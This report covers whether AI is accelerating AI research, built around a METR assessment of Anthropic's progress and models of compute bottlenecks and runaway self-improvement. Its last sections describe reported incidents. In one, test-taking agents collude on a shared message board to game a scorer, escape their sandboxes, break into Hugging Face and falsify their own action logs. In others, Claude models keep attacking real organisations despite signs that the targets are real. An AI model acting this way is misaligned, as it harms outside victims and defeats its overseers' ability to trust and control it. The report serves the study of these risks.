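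METR's own alternative analyses moved it further, from 1.1 to 2.9. The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of easy and hard tasks. A rise in a model's score from 90% to 95% is a small improvement if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than the ones it already solves, and a large one if they are much harder. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

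The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models in the fit. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated. The published scores alone therefore make a faster pace likely but do not establish that the pace doubled. METR's confidence in "around twice" also came from its other evidence, most of which is not public.

### The lower figure for all developers

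When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise was only a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then overstate what the models can do, and Anthropic's own record would be the better guide to its progress.

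The choice of reference period also matters. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to RL and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of METR's reference period comes after that date. If other companies were already moving quickly in those months and Anthropic was not, a baseline that included those companies would be steeper, and any later acceleration would look smaller. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as one reason its estimate could be too high.

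### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the share as "perhaps about 80 percent". In the table's round numbers, the index now rises by 30 points a year instead of 15. At 80 percent, AI would account for 12 of the additional 15 points.

METR reached the 80% figure by judgment rather than by formula. It considered what else could have sped up progress, ruled out the causes that did not fit, and weighed the rest using interviews and internal data. A cause can explain the acceleration only if its own pace changed. For example, if Anthropic's computing power had doubled every year both before and after October 2025, it would have contributed to progress in both periods but could not explain why progress was faster in the second.

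Based on this reasoning, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute.

Hiring was harder to dismiss as an explanation for the steeper slope. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 50% to 100% a year. But Anthropic was also hiring during the reference period, so hiring would help explain the change only if its rate or the quality of the people hired had increased.

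The case that AI speeds up research rests partly on researchers' own accounts. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, answered by emoji, employees estimated in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The staff who respond may be the most enthusiastic users, and an experiment that takes an hour to set up can still wait days for its training run.

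METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration it measured therefore came mainly from people working with AI, and much less from agents working alone.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The causes could have changed in this way, since the agents improved greatly over those twelve months, but such a change is harder to establish than a single cause. Evidence that AI helped in October 2026 does not show that the earlier causes had faded.

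### A late arrival of reasoning models?

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that began that year and is still running, offered a rival explanation after METR's report came out. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale RL for reasoning. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. If each lab sped up once and by a similar amount, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

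This comparison shows that a lab's slope can double with almost no help from AI, but not that Anthropic's doubled that way. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up the training after that release, which only the company's records could confirm.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. A one-time change in training methods should leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, as OpenAI's did. If AI is the main cause, the line should keep bending upwards as the agents improve, unless something else holds research back. Another year of scores would help distinguish them.

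In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labour drove much of the acceleration, but thinks that RL also made some progress easier to achieve.

### Computing power for experiments

METR's finding about compute concerned training, but a company can keep its training runs growing at the old pace and still give researchers many more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) makes this the main objection to the 80% estimate of AI's share of the acceleration in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half after accounting for that expansion.

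The calculation uses a simple model from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and Anthropic also doubles its experiment compute, both relative to their old trends, progress doubles. The labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37.

The share of that doubling due to AI depends on what would have happened otherwise, so a figure such as 80% means little unless that assumption is stated. Without the AI, the pace would be 1.37 times the old one instead of 2, which eliminates 63% of the acceleration. Removing the extra compute instead eliminates 54%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. One could even credit AI with all of the acceleration, on the grounds that Anthropic would not have wanted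 the extra chips if its researchers had not become so fast.

Tadepalli's adjustment also assumes that Anthropic acted on its incentive. It may not have, because chips were scarce and the company also needed them to serve customers. Davidson believes that only labour accelerated, not compute. If experiment compute did not accelerate either, Tadepalli's objection is much weaker.

### What Anthropic redacted

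Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made the work harder to check.

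The reason is plausible, since if a particular change in training had doubled Anthropic's progress, a competitor would pay a great deal to know what it was. But the same rule lets a company withhold the facts that would show whether its progress came from AI or from an ordinary technical advance. In one case, an Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation does not appear in the published version.

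METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability the company gets from the same computing power), and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

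Readers can still examine the index by redrawing the chart, dropping models from it and trying a different break, as dprkay did. They cannot check the attribution to AI in the same way. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for it were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also said much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

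There are some grounds for that trust, since METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence before and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But neither point can replace having a second group of researchers with the same access check the figure. METR also used its access for a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that models from July had crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

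### One company and its own past

METR could compare Anthropic only with Anthropic's own past, so the result includes the effects of anything else that changed after October 2025. An experiment on the whole company would need a second Anthropic with the same staff, chips and ideas but no agents. Other developers cannot serve as a control group because they use agents too.

METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the answer. RL works best on these tasks, so the index may rise faster than a model's usefulness in research that nobody knows how to score. METR considers the link between the index and broader abilities uncertain.

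The result may not carry over to other companies. Anthropic's agents, its supply of chips and its slow start in 2024 all affect the ratio, so OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have a different ratio with equally good agents. METR also published no separate figures for pretraining and RL, and the overall figure would not show whether AI was greatly speeding up one and barely affecting the other.

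## Whether faster tasks mean faster progress

An agent that codes ten times as fast as a person doesn't make AI models improve ten times as fast, because research also involves waiting for training runs, deciding what to try and finding chips to try it on. The overall gain depends on how much of the work agents speed up, and on the extent to which faster work can make up for a shortage of computing power. The gain could also grow if better models speed up the research that leads to still better ones.

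### The slowest part of the job

Suppose a share *f* of a project's time goes on work that agents make *s* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For example, a project might take ten days, five for coding and five for a training run, so *f* is 0.5. Agents that code ten times as fast would cut the coding to half a day and the project to 5.5 days, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, because the training run would still take five days.

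The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice they would adjust, perhaps by starting a second project while they wait or by planning more carefully so that they need fewer runs.

Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people could concentrate on setting directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work. But if people must always do 5% of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, and near that limit better agents add almost nothing. A 20-fold speedup would be a large gain, but progress can keep compounding only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking.

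### Labour and experiment compute

A lab uses labour, from people and agents, and compute for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more compute per worker. At σ = 0, more labour is useless without more compute, just as extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute.

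With equal weight on the two inputs, the standard formula is:

research = (0.5 × labour^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × compute^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of labour times compute. The table shows how much research increases if labour grows and compute stays fixed:

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
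| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 |

The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same results as the bottleneck formula with *f* = 0.5. The last three rows barely differ when labour doubles but differ enormously when it grows a hundredfold. Modest speed-ups are therefore weak evidence of what a huge number of agents could do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. Their second accounted for experiments near the scale of the best models becoming more expensive as those models grow. It was indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour could not make up for a shortage of chips.

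The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but the second version depends heavily on the ratio of research to training compute.

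### From faster researchers to faster models

Kwa started from the eightfold rise in code and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. The estimate depends little on σ, which here describes how well coding substitutes for a researcher's other work. If σ is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by moving time to other tasks, so an eightfold rise in code implies that each hour of coding became about 23 times as productive. If σ is 2, they move time into coding, and the same rise implies that each hour became only about five times as productive. Total research output grows by a factor of about 2.7 in the first case and 2.9 in the second. Kwa's central guess was about 2.5, after accounting for padded code and researchers who divide their time badly.

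Models improve by less than researchers speed up. Redwood Research converts one into the other in two steps:

1. With experiment compute fixed, algorithmic research speeds up by labour^0.55. If everyone works four times as fast, it goes about 2.15 times as fast.
2. About two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast.

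By the same method, Kwa's figure of 2.5 would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would require labour to be about 5.3 times as fast, but Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Labour would need to be 3.7 times as fast if the exponent is 0.7 and 21 times as fast if it is 0.3.

An essay from earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI*, applied similar reasoning to a smaller gain. It estimated that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast but that AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because engineering is only part of the labour research needs.

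Published estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double AI progress differ widely:

| Source | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| Model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | About 8 times |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 times at first, perhaps 10 by late 2026 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times |

The last figure multiplies Anthropic's fourfold staff estimate by ten, because Anthropic said a doubling would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Redwood Research disputes this because, under its formula, making labour 40 times as fast would make progress more than five times as fast. A doubling would require 40 times only if the formula's exponent were about 0.25, which is below Redwood's plausible range. Anthropic may instead have meant that the poll mostly captures impressions, so a poll result of 40 would correspond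 to a much smaller real gain.

Later evidence also counts against the high figure. In October, Anthropic's informal polls gave a speed-up of about 12, while METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If both are even approximately right, doubling progress required a speed-up far below 40.

Cotra worked backwards from the doubling in the pace of overall progress. Since training compute had not sped up, algorithmic progress must have accelerated by more than overall progress, perhaps two to three times. Cotra treated labour and experiment compute as equally important, so labour had to accelerate by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour speedup needed to maintain the new pace to perhaps ten times.

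Cotra notes that this is close to the polls' 12, but the match is weak support because the result depends heavily on the assumed exponent. With the other exponents Redwood Research considers plausible, a threefold acceleration in algorithmic progress could require labour to be 5 to 39 times as fast.

### When progress feeds on itself

All these conversions treat the agents' speed as fixed. But the agents are products of AI research, so faster research soon produces better agents. Ideas also tend to get harder to find, which works against this effect. For instance, a lab can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, and then has to find something else to improve.

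Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out which effect wins. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Progress keeps accelerating, without any more people or chips, if:

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when *A* rises by 1% and AI capability stays the same. It is low when ideas quickly get harder to find.
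- *b* is the percentage change in that rate when AI capability rises by 1%.
- *c* is the percentage rise in capability when *A* rises by 1%.

The threshold is 1 because *A* keeps the same percentage growth only if its yearly improvement rises in proportion to *A*. If *A* is 1% higher but the yearly improvement is only 0.8% larger, the growth rate has fallen.

Call the left-hand side *E*. If it stays constant, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the one before. Starting with a doubling that takes 12 months, the next three would take:

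| *E* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 1.0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 | 7.9 |

In the last row, the formula gives infinite efficiency in under eight years. Efficiency would reach some limit before then, but progress could be extremely fast in the meantime. Forecasters call such runaway growth a software intelligence explosion when it happens without extra chips.

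The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because even in a lab with no human researchers, every improvement could make the next one take longer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number to express the same condition, like the number that determines whether an epidemic grows or dies out. It compares the research gain from each improvement with the added difficulty of the next, so no particular level of intelligence triggers runaway growth.

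METR's measured acceleration doesn't show that *E* is above 1, because Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout the period.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three parts to compare it with data. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year in their data, so doubling effort produced about one doubling of efficiency. That doubling is worth about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point.

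They then estimated how much each point had raised researchers' output. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Even if output had since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, though it was getting stronger.

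However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If researchers became 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and reached 4 times over the last six, the gain would be 4% per point at first and then 18%, which is above the threshold. On the other hand, the fourfold figure covers people's output, while research effort also includes experiment compute. Applying Redwood Research's exponent for labour lowers the 9% average to about 5%.

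The threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 9%, the same as the observed average. But effort may have grown faster lately. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

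Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating AI progress as a single quantity. If it were one, enough first-year computer science students could together outperform a great AI researcher. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. An explosion requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

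efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ falls when researchers duplicate one another's work. As AI technology improves, efficiency rises at rate η and the human-only share of tasks shrinks at rate μ. σ now measures how well one research task can substitute for another.

Efficiency and capability both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, a huge amount of AI work ends up waiting on the tasks that people still do. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

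Tadepalli estimated a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, which could only make an explosion harder, so its 49% is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing that the answer depends mainly on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

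### Forecasts after the METR assessment

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect a much faster transition. The day after it was published, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. By default, Cotra expects automation to speed researchers up more and more as models improve.

The AI Futures Project published more detailed forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without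 AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
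| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The forecast dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because they all rely on recent data from Anthropic, including staff polls, an index that Claude helps to grade, and METR's partly redacted assessment. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, the forecasts will all be wrong in the same way. Todd also raised the possibility of a one-off jump from a larger training run in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

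The February date is the most doubtful. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that matched that acceleration meant relying on rare outcomes from a model that had just made a bad prediction. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. They offered several explanations for the bad prediction but reached no strong conclusion.

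Their views had also changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At that time Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A large revision is reasonable after surprising evidence, but this one also shows how much the new dates depend on one assessment.

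### Compute, diminishing returns and judgement

A sceptic can accept that agents made progress unusually fast in 2026 and still expect the acceleration to fade. One reason is that agents may speed up only some kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs on chips. If the code already runs at half the maximum possible speed, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Progress on such tasks could produce a temporary speed-up that ends when the remaining problems are ones that agents handle badly.

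OpenAI's recent results show that one part of development can speed up without overall progress speeding up as much. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Scores for overall capability have not risen correspondingly faster, and researchers disagree about why.

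Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute. Some methods help small models only slightly but large ones a lot, so past estimates of efficiency include gains that appeared because companies kept building larger models. If the number of chips stopped growing, the same methods would help less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old.

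A small effect could still matter when the estimated return is so close to 1. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a year's new algorithms appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3, but by only 2.5 when tested at the previous year's scale. That is about a quarter less growth in logarithmic terms. The same reduction would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.8, which is too low to sustain the explosion. Companies could measure the real effect by training small models with their newest methods.

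*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute. Under this assumption, a runaway loop in software alone is impossible, and slower growth in compute also slows the growth of time horizons. Because the model assumes this dependence, it isn't evidence that such a loop is impossible.

Anthropic's recent disclosures make training compute look like less of a constraint. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan also says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that total includes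 reinforcement learning. A reply in the same thread points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Reinforcement learning partly explains how capabilities rose without much larger models. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Better training methods can therefore raise capability a lot without a better base model.

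This weakens the argument that progress needs ever-larger training runs, but it is little evidence about how much compute experiments need. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train may depend on thousands of smaller runs that tested which methods to use, and the published total excludes them. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs also cannot count on getting more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

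Research judgement could be an equally firm limit. Anthropic acknowledges that the ability to choose good problems might not improve with more compute and data, and that progress could then stall until someone finds a new kind of model. It considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has stopped improving. This evidence is limited because an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it begins to bend, and judgement is one of the hardest abilities to measure. The forecast that extends the recent trend in research taste assumes this ability will keep improving through 2027.

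## Incidents in research and test environments

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that labs can keep running more capable agents on their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI had to shut down part of its training infrastructure because models it was testing had broken into it. The models had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more incidents over the next two months. In the best-documented cases, the models were taking tests or undergoing training, not doing research for the lab.

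### Warning signs at OpenAI

The incident began on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task during a training run. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files that it could not reach without internet access, and it tried to break into an internal service that supplies agents with software. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and answered them, until agents that should have worked separately were using the service as a shared message board. By 26 May, some had reached the internet.

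OpenAI missed several chances to step in. In late May, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a security test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the software service, and the next day OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Security staff rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or its significance. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

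### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent has to attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

A prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI calls the prototype an "internal-only research model" because a few staff used it for internal research, but it was being tested during the incident.

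On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. They also misused an account at another company and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider.

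Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but it did not link this activity to the attack until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

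According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee study the agents' records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

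The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and within hours they had worked out the flags by other means. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

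OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the flags, and it implies that hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive.

Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as permission. METR found that agents joined in because they thought the group's work would be broadly useful and because they tended to help their peers. Some ran experiments to get information for the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own scores. A few refused to take part, including one that called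 the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

About 7% of the agents METR studied also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a false record would mislead a human reader just as well.

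OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. During one of the prototype's training runs, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded them for it. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. OpenAI had also trained models to work in groups, and it believes this habit spread to agents that should have worked alone. The hardest tasks made the behaviour worse. The 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

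METR's investigation could not test this explanation, because the agents' training and OpenAI's response were outside its scope. METR also could not run the prototype. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR warns that these AI analysts were often unreliable and missed some of the falsified records. The main facts are more certain because the agents' messages and Hugging Face's separate investigation also support them.

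### The pause and where the computing power went

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs agents' workspaces during training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. Five days after the shutdown, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), research did not stop entirely. Some work resumed under new controls during those weeks, but the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold in late August.

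A second set of restrictions followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Astra could then run only in more secure environments, and many projects had to wait until staff moved them there.

In the following week, the number of GPUs (the chips used for training) allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. For these percentages to fit together, the other models must have started with almost three times as many chips as the Astra-class models. Out of every 100 chips in the RL work that OpenAI analysed, the change would look like this:

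| Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total in use | 100 | 97.7 |

The restriction mostly moved computing power to other models. Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra, which supports this reading. Anyone hoping to slow AI development by restricting a single model would face the same substitution.

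However, the figures cover only one week of RL work. Astra's allocation had already fallen since 20 July, and most of what remained before 7 August was used to test the new safety and security measures, so 59.2% is not the full reduction. Research may also have slowed even though the chips stayed in use, because researchers may learn less about the next model from experiments on an older one. OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delay to its frontier research.

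### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR.

In all four, Claude was taking a security test built by the same outside partner and had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had set up the environment incorrectly and left the connection open. Claude then attacked real organisations:

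| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, could not abort the task, and broke into outside systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
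| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

The Opus 4.6 case dates from January 2026, so it went unnoticed for at least six months. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic delegated its first search to an AI agent, which missed the case. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the attack.

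Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had been wrongly told that nothing it could reach was real. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude had also interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued its task recklessly.

The revised view rests partly on experiments with Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier steps of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Researchers also replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop was less reassuring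 than it first appeared, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and later restarted them with tighter controls. The company also paused its riskier RL tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

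### Further escapes and a second pause

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions in its own security tests. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) counts 19, including attempts to create false identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a faulty sandbox doesn't explain the model's actions. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests at about the same time.

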